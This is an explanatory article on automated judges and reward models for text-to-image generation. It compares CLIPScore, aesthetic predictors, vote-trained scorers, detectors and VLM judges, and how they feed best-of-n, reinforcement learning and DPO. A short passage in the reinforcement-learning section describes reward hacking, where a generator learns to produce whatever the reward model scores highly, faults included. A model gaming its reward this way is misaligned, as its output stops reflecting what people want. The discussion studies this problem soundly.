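# Why no single automated judge covers every aspect of a generated image, and what follows for reward models in text-to-image alignment

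## What is a reward model for images asked to judge?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators start from random noise and work toward an image in steps. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main designs. To build a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images until only noise remains, then train a neural network to reverse the process. A flow-matching model learns a velocity field that carries noise to images. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt can produce many different pictures, some better than others.

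People are the obvious judges. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, still treat human evaluation as the gold standard, but note that human studies struggle to keep up with new models. Crowd ratings are fairly cheap. Crowd workers supplied 13,500 ratings at about eight cents each for *TerraVis* (2026), a benchmark of whether images make sense as pictures of the world. Expert annotation costs more. The 15 experts behind *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) cost about $15,000 in all, and none of them rated more than 30 images a day. If a training run generated 16 images for each of 10,000 prompts, 15 experts rating 30 images a day each would need almost a year to rate them all, and each update to the generator would be delayed until a batch of ratings was finished. Crowd workers could rate every image once for about $13,000, so the delay is probably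 a bigger obstacle than the money.

An automated judge is any system that, given a prompt, scores an image or picks the better of two. A judge becomes a reward model when its score is used to select a generator's images or to train the generator. Alignment means tuning a generator toward what people want.

### The aspects of an image

A model might generate three images for the prompt "a woman holding a red umbrella beside two white dogs, watercolour". Image A is attractive but has only one dog. Image B contains everything in the prompt but looks flat. Image C is correct and attractive, except that the woman's hand has six fingers.

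Each picture fails on a different aspect, meaning a quality that a person can judge separately from the others. Picture A fails on prompt fidelity, which is how far the image shows what the prompt asked for. (Many authors call this "text-image alignment", which is unrelated to alignment in the sense above.) Picture B fails on aesthetic quality, which is how attractive people find the image regardless of the prompt. Picture C has an artifact, a visible generation error. Raters can judge one aspect at a time if the instructions are clear. For example, in the human study for *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), raters judging prompt fidelity had a checklist of what the prompt required and were told to ignore style.

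*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits prompt fidelity into five parts, and the umbrella prompt needs all of them: objects (a woman, an umbrella and dogs), attributes (red and white), actions (holding), spatial relations (beside) and counts (two). Most of this falls under compositional correctness, which is whether objects have the attributes, number and positions the prompt gives them. The benchmarks in *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) also include relations such as "holding" and "wearing" in compositional correctness. An image that ignores the word "watercolour" fails on prompt fidelity too, even if its composition is correct.

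Composition, unlike compositional correctness, is the visual arrangement of the picture, including its framing, balance and placement. The taxonomy in *COMPASS* (2026) has eleven types, including symmetry, leading lines and the rule of thirds, where the main subject sits near the lines or intersections of a three-by-three grid. None of these depends on the prompt, so Image A could be beautifully composed with only one dog. A picture that crams the woman and both dogs into a corner could have perfect compositional correctness despite being poorly composed.

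The word "composition" means different things in different papers. Parthasarathy and colleagues use it in their tables as the column heading for compositional correctness, which they define by things like the direction and location of objects. In the *VisionReward* (2024) checklist, "composition" covers symmetry and richness, so the two papers' composition scores are not comparable. The checklist's "fidelity" heading covers hands, faces and bodies, not fidelity to the prompt.

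Anatomy remains hard for image generators. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 generators on a checklist of 56 points, scoring each point 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence. The best generator averaged 20.9 on anatomical fidelity, so even if none of its passes were rated excellent, at least 65% of the pictures to which the point applied must have failed. These scores came from an automated judge applying a strict standard, whereas human reviewers who rated pictures more broadly gave the leading generator, GPT Image 2, 9.48 out of 10 for quality.

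Safety is the remaining aspect that most lists include. If the woman with the umbrella is naked and the prompt didn't call for nudity, the image fails on safety, however well it does on other aspects. Chen and colleagues count violent, shocking and sexual content as unsafe, even when it appears in only a small part of the image.

The number of aspects is partly a matter of choice. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used four, and its raters scored every image separately on each. One of the four was "content coherence", which a chart titled "growth" would fail if its values were falling.

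### From votes to a score

Most reward models for images learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two images for one prompt, with a label saying which one people preferred. Comparisons suit the subject, since people's relative judgements of images are often more reliable than their absolute ones, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, point out. The usual way to turn the labels into scores is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each image a scalar score $r$, a single number standing for the whole judgement, and ties the scores to the votes:

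$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Equivalently, the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 people in 100 prefer A to B, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5, and the difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. A 90/10 split gives ln 9, about 2.2.

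The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two images' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every picture for the umbrella prompt would change no prediction, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Votes between images for the same prompt therefore cannot determine how scores for *different* prompts compare. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out that, in practice, people train these models on pairs and then use them to score images one at a time.

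The scorer is a neural network that takes an image $x$ and a prompt $c$ and returns $r(x,c)$. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters to make the observed votes as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

over the dataset, where $x_w$ is the winner of a pair and $x_l$ the loser. The 60/40 case shows what this does. Write $d$ for $r(A)-r(B)$. The average loss over the hundred votes is 0.693 at $d=0$. It reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $d=0.41$, and at $d=3$ it has climbed to 1.25. A scorer that is far too sure of A pays heavily for the 40 people who chose B.

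Real datasets seldom have a hundred votes on one pair, so the network has to generalise from similar images, which takes many votes overall. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) started with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, and added a layer that outputs one number. They fitted it to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, after filtering out careless voters and poor prompts.

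A label that records which of two images a person preferred can leave out both indifference and the reason for the choice. The standard formula for fitting reward models to these labels doesn't allow for ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a work on video generation, reports that models fitted with it often give quite different scores to clips that people found equally good, while a variant that assigns ties their own probability keeps the scores nearly equal. The label also doesn't show why image A was ranked above image B, for example because B was missing a dog. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, observe that the images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and correctness all at once, so a model can rank many pairs correctly by judging only how the images look.

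### Four uses of the score

The simplest use leaves the generator alone. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces $n$ images for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} r(x_i, c)$$

Su and colleagues went up to $n=50$. The compute required grows with $n$, and selection cannot find a picture with two dogs if none of the 50 has two dogs.

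Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so that high-scoring images become more likely from the start. The usual objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x\sim p_\theta(\cdot|c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the generator in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p_\theta$ has moved from $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the generator can learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including faults (reward hacking).

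Ouyang and colleagues give the exact solution to this problem, a tuned generator that produces each image with its original probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original generator produces A and B equally often, and A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 60/40 split in the vote. With $\beta=1$, the tuned generator produces A 1.5 times as often as B, which matches the vote. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the generator rarely produces B even though 40 people in 100 preferred it. Actual training only approximates this solution, but lowering $\beta$ still shifts the output further toward A.

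Wu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can train an image generator by treating each denoising step as an action and the finished image's score as the reward. A popular family of methods, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several images for one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose A, B and C score 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9. The average is 1.1, and after division by the standard deviation their advantages are about +1.4, −0.5 and −0.9. The update then makes images like A more likely and images like B and C less likely, even though only B and C show two dogs. Reinforcement learning is now routine, and all ten technical reports on frontier systems that Wu and colleagues examined, from April 2025 to April 2026, include it as a training stage.

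A third route is to backpropagate the reward, which is possible because many reward models are differentiable. One can compute how a small change to each pixel would raise the score, and pass that information back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. This gives a less noisy training signal than trial and error but takes far more memory, because the computer has to keep or recompute the intermediate results of every step it passes back through. Ouyang and colleagues list some remedies, such as passing the gradient back through fewer steps or training only a small set of added weights. A judge that only answers in words can't be used this way because it provides no gradient.

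Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the explicit reward during training. The solution above works in reverse too: given the original generator and the tuned one, the reward must equal $\beta \ln (p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, since both images in a pair share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the generator alone:

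$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the loss raises the probability of winners relative to losers, compared with the original generator. If people label the pairs, no reward model is involved. A judge can also label them by scoring two newly generated images and marking the higher-scoring one as the winner. Unless someone filters the pairs, the size of the gap then has no effect, so a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 3.

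### What a comprehensive judge would have to do

To cover an image completely, a judge would have to rank images correctly on each aspect. Here, that means placing B and C above A on prompt fidelity, A and C above B on aesthetic quality, and A and B above C on freedom from artifacts. It would also have to weigh the aspects as people do for that particular prompt when combining them into one verdict.

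If each of the three images gets one point for every one of these aspects on which it does well, all three score two points. Judging every aspect correctly would still leave them tied, so their final order depends entirely on how the aspects are weighted.

In the data of Parthasarathy and colleagues, people's overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetic quality and every other aspect measured, except whether the image contained the right objects. Weights based on these ratings would favour A. But the raters were about forty AI researchers looking at images for stock benchmark prompts, with one rater per pair. Someone who wants a portrait of a friend with her two dogs would presumably reject A at once.

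The weights also depend on the prompt's wording. Ban and colleagues sort prompts into strict, neutral and open. In their example of creative freedom, a country road in an Impressionist style, a generator may add flowers or a passer-by, which would count against the image if the prompt were strict. The umbrella prompt looks strict because it specifies a count and two colours. Classifying prompts is also uncertain. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, the automatic classifier's labels matched theirs for 77.8% of the prompts, or 89.5% when the labels were reduced to strict or not strict.

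A judge that marks every aspect perfectly but always applies the same weights will mispredict people's votes on prompts where they care about something else. A judge can also predict most votes from attractiveness alone, without detecting the second dog. Ban and colleagues hold that "no single reward signal captures the full range of human preference". This doesn't rule out using a single model, because one model can output many signals. The judge that Li and colleagues trained, for example, gives a separate mark for each of its 56 points.

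## How do the different kinds of judge work, and what does each miss?

A fault can lower a judge's score only if the judge receives the relevant information and gives it some weight. A judge without the prompt can't mark image A down for its missing dog. A judge that has the prompt but receives only a tiny copy of the picture will probably miss the sixth finger in image C. Researchers have built several kinds of judge since 2021, and each misses something different.

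### CLIPScore and the bag of words

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, contains one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the two networks to grade captions for photographs, and other researchers later applied the same score to images generated from prompts.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images and captions from the web. Each training step takes a batch of them and adjusts the networks so that an image's vector moves toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. To score a new picture, one takes the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector $u$ and the image's vector $v$, and rescales it:

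$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(u,v),\,0\big), \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The factor of 2.5 only rescales the scores. Hessel and colleagues generally got cosines between 0 and about 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 spreads these over the range from 0 to 1. For example, if images A, B and C had cosines of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.33, their scores would be 0.825, 0.80 and 0.825.

Image A, with one dog, could quite plausibly do as well as the others. CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection in which it doesn't matter which adjective belongs to which noun. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gave CLIP an image with two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"). CLIP chose correctly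 62% of the time for attributes and 56% for spatial relations, where guessing would give 50%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute CLIP's weak grasp of attributes and relations to its training task, which is to match images with their captions. A batch of web captions seldom includes both a red umbrella with white dogs and a white umbrella with red dogs, so matching individual words is usually enough to find the right caption. When they shuffled the words of the captions in two standard datasets, most models were only slightly worse at pairing captions with images. Adding reordered captions and near-identical images to the training batches improved CLIP's grasp of attributes and relations.

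The image and text vectors contain information that the cosine between them doesn't capture. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this with computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. A simple linear classifier could tell which colour belonged to which object 96% of the time from the image vector alone, and every time from the text vector. But the cosine was higher for the correct caption than for the swapped one only 56% of the time. The two networks encode the pairing of colour and object differently, and a linear transformation of the text vectors partly corrects the mismatch, so the problem with colours may be easy to fix. Spatial relations look harder. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP keeps 94% of the signal that a plain bag of words carries about colour, but only 19% of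 the signal that it carries about spatial relations.

CLIPScore can miss the sixth finger in image C for different reasons. The original version uses a CLIP model that shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into 49 patches. If image C is 1,024 pixels wide, a finger 20 pixels across shrinks to about four. Later CLIP models use finer patches, but web captions rarely include the number of fingers on a hand, so training on them does little to teach CLIP to count fingers.

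### Aesthetic predictors

An aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, built in 2022 by Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces how he made it. A small network takes CLIP's image vector and predicts the rating, from 1 to 10, that people would give the picture. About 60% of the 428,632 training images came from a website for photography contests. Another 34% were early AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%.

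In a hypothetical rating of the umbrella pictures, A might get 6.4, B 4.9 and C 6.3. Image A would get 6.4 for any prompt, even one asking for a bowl of soup.

The predictor's scores also reflect its raters' taste. Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 works from the online art encyclopedia WikiArt. It gave at least 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 Picassos. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. If a user asks for an abstract painting, this judge will tend to give a lower score to a generator that complies. A request for a watercolour is probably safer, since 26 of the 177 works from New York's Metropolitan Museum that scored at least 6.5 were watercolours.

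Some of the training data fits the task badly. Contest voters rated photographs relative to a theme, so a 7 for "fear" and a 7 for "skyscapes" aren't comparable, and photographs on unpleasant themes tended to get lower ratings. The predictor treated all these ratings as one scale. It also learned from average ratings, which hide disagreement, and the photographs that divided voters tended to be the unconventional ones.

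### Scorers that learn from votes

ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 all learn from preference pairs. They differ in the votes they are trained on and in their backbone, the pretrained network that supplies the features.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses BLIP, an image-and-text model, and combines its image and text features through cross-attention. This lets the network relate individual words to particular parts of the picture before it produces a score, whereas CLIP compares one finished vector for the image with another for the text. Annotators rated images for 8,878 prompts from real users on how well they matched the prompt, on "fidelity" (which covers picture quality) and on harmlessness. They then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt, which produced 136,892 pairs. The training loss uses only the rankings, not the separate ratings.

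PickScore and HPSv2, also from 2023, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on votes. PickScore's dataset has 584,000 pairs judged by users, and HPSv2's has 798,000 judged by annotators (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*). Because people vote for attractive pictures, both scores respond to aesthetic quality, which CLIPScore was never meant to measure. Fine-tuning could also weaken CLIP's tendency to treat a prompt as a bag of words, but only if enough votes depend on which object has which colour. Most of these votes compared images from Stable Diffusion and related models, so scoring newer styles requires extrapolation.

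For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues changed both the backbone, now the full vision-language model Qwen2-VL followed by a small network that outputs a score, and the data. They collected 1.17 million pairs, using pictures from 16 generators and real photographs to represent the top of the quality range. They chose the photographs with an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10% in each category, so HPSv3 probably inherited some of that older predictor's biases. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair on aesthetic quality, closeness to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed weights. Training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among the annotators, except for pairs taken from users' choices on the image service Midjourney. This presumably excluded pairs on which people split 60 to 40, so HPSv3 learned mostly from clear cases.

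HPSv3 also replaces the single score with a bell curve, which has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$. The probability that people prefer A to B is then an average over both curves:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\iint \sigma(r_A-r_B)\,\mathcal N(r_A\mid\mu_A,s_A)\,\mathcal N(r_B\mid\mu_B,s_B)\,dr_A\,dr_B$$

If two images' mean scores are one point apart and the scores have no spread, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring image is preferred is 0.73. With a standard deviation of 1 for each score, it drops to about 0.68. If the label for that pair is wrong, the loss with this spread is about 1.13 instead of 1.31, so the model can reduce the effect of careless votes by predicting a larger spread.

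Suppose HPSv3 gave the three images 9.2, 7.9 and 9.0 (again invented). Its design doesn't prevent it from detecting the second dog or the extra finger, but whether they affect the score depends on how often such details decided votes in the training data. Like the votes, the score doesn't show why image B came last. Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) add in *DyCoRM* that people's priorities vary with the task. For instance, a designer may care most about readable text, while someone illustrating a story may care most about a character's expression.

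### A generator as the judge's backbone

All of these scorers start from networks trained to match or describe images. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (June 2026) started from an image generator instead. They argue that a network must already represent structure, visual quality and the link between prompt and picture to generate good images, so its internal features should be useful for judging them too.

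The method uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose main network has about 8 billion parameters and 38 layers. The generator's own encoder first compresses the image into a grid of numbers called a latent. Since the generator was trained on noisy inputs, the method mixes 0.5% noise into the latent. The latent and the prompt then pass through the layers together. At four of the layers, the method averages the features over all positions in the image. A small network turns the four averages into one score, and training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the same mixture of votes as HPSv3.

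DiT-Reward predicted votes slightly better than HPSv3 did, so using a generator's features to judge images seems sound. The features were informative even when Yang and colleagues left the generator's weights unchanged and trained only the small network at the end. If the generator being trained uses the same latents, the judge can also score them without first turning them into pixels, which made it 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3.

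Averaging over image positions may be a weakness for image C. If the hand fills 1% of the picture, its positions make up 1% of the average, although the network's attention layers can carry some information about it to other positions. The score also discards the features at the prompt's words. Yang and colleagues suggest adding them, because generators trained with DiT-Reward followed prompts somewhat less well than those trained with HPSv3.

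### Object detectors

A detector runs a list of checks on an image instead of scoring a general impression. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is built around Mask2Former, a network that outlines and labels the objects in a picture. Mask2Former was trained on photographs from the COCO dataset to recognize 80 kinds of everyday object.

For each prompt, the program checks that the required objects are present and counts them if the prompt gives a number. The detector's confidence threshold is normally 0.3, but it is 0.9 for counting because lower values produced too many duplicates. To check position, the program compares the centres of the boxes around two objects and requires a minimum distance between them. To check colour, it crops the picture to the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose among the possible colours. The image scores 1 if it passes every check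 and 0 otherwise.

GenEval's own prompts are simpler than the umbrella prompt, but the same checks would mostly work. Image A gets 0 because it has only one dog. B and C both get 1, despite the flat colours and six fingers. The prompt asks for a woman, but COCO's only label for people is "person", so a man with the umbrella would pass. GenEval also doesn't check for "holding". But B could fail by mistake. Ghosh and colleagues found that overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box, and that simple artistic renderings such as clip art confuse the detector. It might well count two white dogs sitting close together in a loose watercolour as one.

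The approach worked well in 2023 for photographs of a few separate objects. Its largest advantage over CLIPScore was in counting, where its agreement with people was 22 points higher. Unlike a single similarity score, the program also reports which check failed.

For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures that eight generators had made from the original GenEval prompts. GenEval's score was close to the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022 (44.8% correct against 42.5%), but 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025 (75.4% against 93.1%). Papers often present improvements of two or three points on this benchmark as progress. When a language model expanded the prompts, people marked at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators as correct, so there was little left for GenEval to measure.

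The detector hadn't changed, but the new pictures looked less like its training photographs. COCO's dining tables are usually photographed from above, with chairs or people around them. When the generator Bagel drew a good table in a different setting, the detector labelled it a bench and failed the picture. *EPIC* (2026) also suggests that GenEval rejects good pictures. Of 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected, GPT-5.5 judged that 190 satisfied the prompt. That audit relied on another automated judge, and because it covered only rejections, it doesn't show how many bad pictures GenEval accepted.

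Grounding DINO is a detector that takes the names of objects as text, so it isn't limited to 80 kinds. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used it as a reward in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had an artifact. In 143 of the pairs, both pictures got the same score. A warped handle on a handbag doesn't change the score if the detector still finds a handbag to the left of a toaster.

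### Questions about the prompt

TIFA, another method from 2023, gets around fixed lists of objects by asking questions. A language model turns the prompt into $N$ questions with expected answers $a_i$. A VLM looks at the picture and gives its own answers $\hat a_i$, and the score is the share that match:

$$\text{TIFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

The umbrella prompt might produce nine questions: is there a woman, is there an umbrella, is it red, is she holding it, are there dogs, are there two, are they white, are they beside her, and is the image a watercolour? If all the answers are correct, image A scores 8/9, or 0.89, and B and C score 1. No question covers fingers or flat colours, because the prompt mentions neither. The language model may also omit a question, and Kamath and colleagues point out that this becomes a problem as prompts get more complicated.

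A VLM may answer yes when asked whether the dogs are white, even if the picture has no dogs. Davidsonian Scene Graph, also from 2023, deals with this by arranging the questions in a graph, so that the question about colour counts only if the answer to "Are there dogs?" was yes.

VQAScore (2024) needs only one question, $q(c)$, which asks whether the image shows the prompt $c$ and requests a one-word answer. The score is the probability that the VLM $M$ assigns to "yes":

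$$\text{VQAScore}=P_M\big(\text{``yes''}\mid x,\,q(c)\big)$$

A probability gives a finer scale than counting right answers. For example, hypothetical images A, B and C might score 0.55, 0.93 and 0.92. A probability also has a gradient, so anyone with the VLM's weights can backpropagate the score into a generator. But a score from a single question doesn't show why image A got 0.55.

For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per object, attribute, count or relation and averages the probabilities of the correct answers. A geometric mean separates an image with one clear error from a correct image more than an ordinary mean does. Suppose image A gets 0.95 on eight of the nine umbrella questions and 0.05 on the number of dogs, while image B gets 0.95 on all nine. Image B scores 0.95 with either mean. Image A scores 0.85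 with the ordinary mean but 0.68 with the geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the product of the nine values.

The drift persists when a VLM replaces the detector. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three successive releases of Qwen's VLM. Each release matched human judgments well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones. The drop was smaller for Soft-TIFA, possibly because a question about one dog is less sensitive to a new style than a question about the whole scene. VLMs also judged verbs more strictly than people did, so an image of a woman whose grip on an umbrella is half hidden could lose points on "holding".

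Some evidence suggests that all these questions add little. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon et al. (2024) tested TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph and other VLM-based methods, and found that they did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on difficult errors that generators had made naturally. The VLMs in those tests dated from 2024 or earlier and were much weaker than today's. Kamath and colleagues got good results for Soft-TIFA with a 2025 model, but they used template prompts and compared it with TIFA and VQAScore rather than with CLIPScore. Newer VLMs have probably widened the lead over CLIPScore, though neither study shows by how much.

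### A general VLM with a rubric

The questions in TIFA and its successors cover only the prompt. Users can also ask a VLM about hands, lighting or nudity, and a rubric is a written list of such criteria. As an outside check on DiT-Reward, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash score each image separately for prompt fidelity, visual quality, realism and richness of detail.

In an invented example, a judge with a rubric might give umbrella picture A 6 out of 10 for prompt fidelity and 9 for aesthetic quality, B 10 and 5, and C 10 and 9 but only 3 for freedom from artifacts. Each fault shows up in a separate score. A rubric-based judge is the only design here that can cover every aspect without new training, because changing what it judges only requires changing its instructions.

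The VLM still has to detect the fault. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) gives an example in which the prompt specified the wording on a road sign. One picture had misspelt and garbled lettering, and people preferred the other. GPT-4o compared the two, judged the signs similar, and chose the picture with the garbled lettering for its more attractive sky.

A well-worded question helps a VLM detect artifacts. Hong and colleagues used about 200 pictures, some with artifacts and some without, to automatically refine the question they put to a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The final question asks only about unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This is the VQAScore method with a question about artifacts, such as extra fingers, instead of one about the prompt. It detected artifacts better than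 any of the eight existing reward models they tried, but it doesn't check whether the picture matches the prompt, so it misses errors such as an absent dog.

A VLM can compare two pictures instead of scoring one. It then doesn't have to decide what a 7 means, but the order of the pictures can influence its answer. Hu and colleagues therefore had their panel of VLMs judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge picks whichever picture comes first both times, its two votes cancel out. Comparing pictures also takes many more judgements in training. Scoring 16 images for one prompt takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 with both orders.

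Relying on a company's model also makes old scores hard to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues note that GPT-4o, a common judge in recent benchmarks, changes over time and could disappear. They recommend strong open models instead.

### What is still in use

CLIPScore and the LAION predictor are mainly of historical interest as rewards. Hong and colleagues list several systems that trained generators on them between 2023 and 2025, often alongside other scores. In their own experiments, from January 2026, they used HPSv2, Grounding DINO and a VLM fine-tuned to check prompt fidelity as training rewards, and used the LAION predictor, PickScore and VQAScore only to monitor the results. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3 as the baseline for DiT-Reward. Ban and colleagues combine rubrics with a reward model that has the same basic design as HPSv3.

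Older judges stay in use longer for evaluation. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026) still evaluates its generators with GenEval's original detector, PickScore, and questions with dependencies between them, as in Davidsonian Scene Graph.

The table shows which aspects each design can detect in principle, not how well it detects them. The scorers that learn from votes, which take up two rows, combine every aspect into a single number.

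| Kind of judge | Objects and colours | Counts and relations | Aesthetic quality | Composition | Artifacts | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (CLIPScore) | Yes, but often not which colour goes with which object | Faintly | No | No | No | No |
| Aesthetic predictor (LAION) | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Votes, with a CLIP or BLIP backbone (ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | If voters considered it |
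| Votes, with a VLM or generator backbone (HPSv3, DiT-Reward) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If voters considered it |
| Object detector (GenEval, Grounding DINO) | Yes, for objects it can recognise | Counts and positions, but not actions | No | No | No | No |
| Questions about the prompt (TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph, VQAScore) | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the prompt specifies it | No | No |
| General VLM with a rubric | Yes | Yes | If the rubric asks | If the rubric asks | If the rubric asks | If the rubric asks |

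## How accurate are the judges on each aspect of an image?

A judge whose design allows it to detect a fault may still miss it in practice. To measure accuracy, researchers take pairs of images in which people have already chosen the better one and count how often the judge picks the same image. Random guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time. Three studies cover most of the judges described above. Two of them test aspects separately, mostly with models from 2024. The third covers newer models, but its labels only record which image people preferred overall.

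### Separate pairs for each aspect

Chen and colleagues built MJ-Bench with separate sets of image pairs for prompt fidelity, safety and artifacts. For prompt fidelity, a VLM picked pairs from three existing datasets and people checked them. To make some of the safety pairs, they had a language model remove the one or two most toxic words from a prompt, then generated an image from each version. For others, they took sexual images and covered the offending parts using an inpainting model, which redraws a chosen region. They also used inpainting for many of the artifact pairs, masking a hand, face or limb and having the model fill the gap with a distorted one. Other artifact pairs set a sharp picture against a blurred one.

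The table gives results for nine of the 21 judges. Where a cell has two percentages, the first counts ties as errors and the second leaves them out. Bold marks the best result among all 21.

| Judge | Prompt fidelity | Artifacts | Safety | Bias test (share of pairs with near-equal scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38.1 / 59.5 | 34.4 / 68.4 | 12.7 / 33.3 | 57.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.3 / 38.8 | 7.5 / 36.5 | **44.0** / 65.6 | 68.7 |
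| LAION predictor | 32.4 / 52.7 | 69.6 / 92.5 | 27.0 / 53.6 | 61.4 |
| PickScore | 58.8 / 64.6 | 83.8 / 89.6 | 37.2 / 42.2 | 31.0 |
| HPS-v2.1 | 47.3 / **70.1** | 67.3 / 93.5 | 18.8 / 41.3 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.0 / 50.8 | 12.4 / 51.6 | 24.8 / 50.2 | **83.7** |
| GPT-4 with vision | 66.1 / 67.0 | 90.4 / 96.5 | 26.5 / 97.6 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 / 62.5 | **97.6** / **98.7** | 35.3 / **100.0** | 65.8 |
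| Gemini Ultra | **67.2** / 69.0 | 55.7 / 96.7 | 13.1 / 95.1 | 55.6 |

No judge comes first on every measure. Chen and colleagues report nine columns of results, including three for bias, and seven different judges come first in at least one column.

Some of this comes from the treatment of ties. For a judge that scores one image at a time, a tie means that the two scores differ by less than a set threshold. Suppose a judge is right on a share $c$ of the pairs, wrong on a share $w$, and tied on the rest. Then

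$$\text{accuracy with ties}=c,\qquad \text{accuracy without ties}=\frac{c}{c+w}$$

GPT-4o chose the safe image in 35.3% of the safety pairs and tied on practically all the others. BLIP-2, an image-and-text model that works here much like CLIPScore, has the highest safety accuracy with ties, but its two accuracy figures imply that it preferred the unsafe image in about 23% of pairs. For most purposes, GPT-4o is surely the better safety judge.

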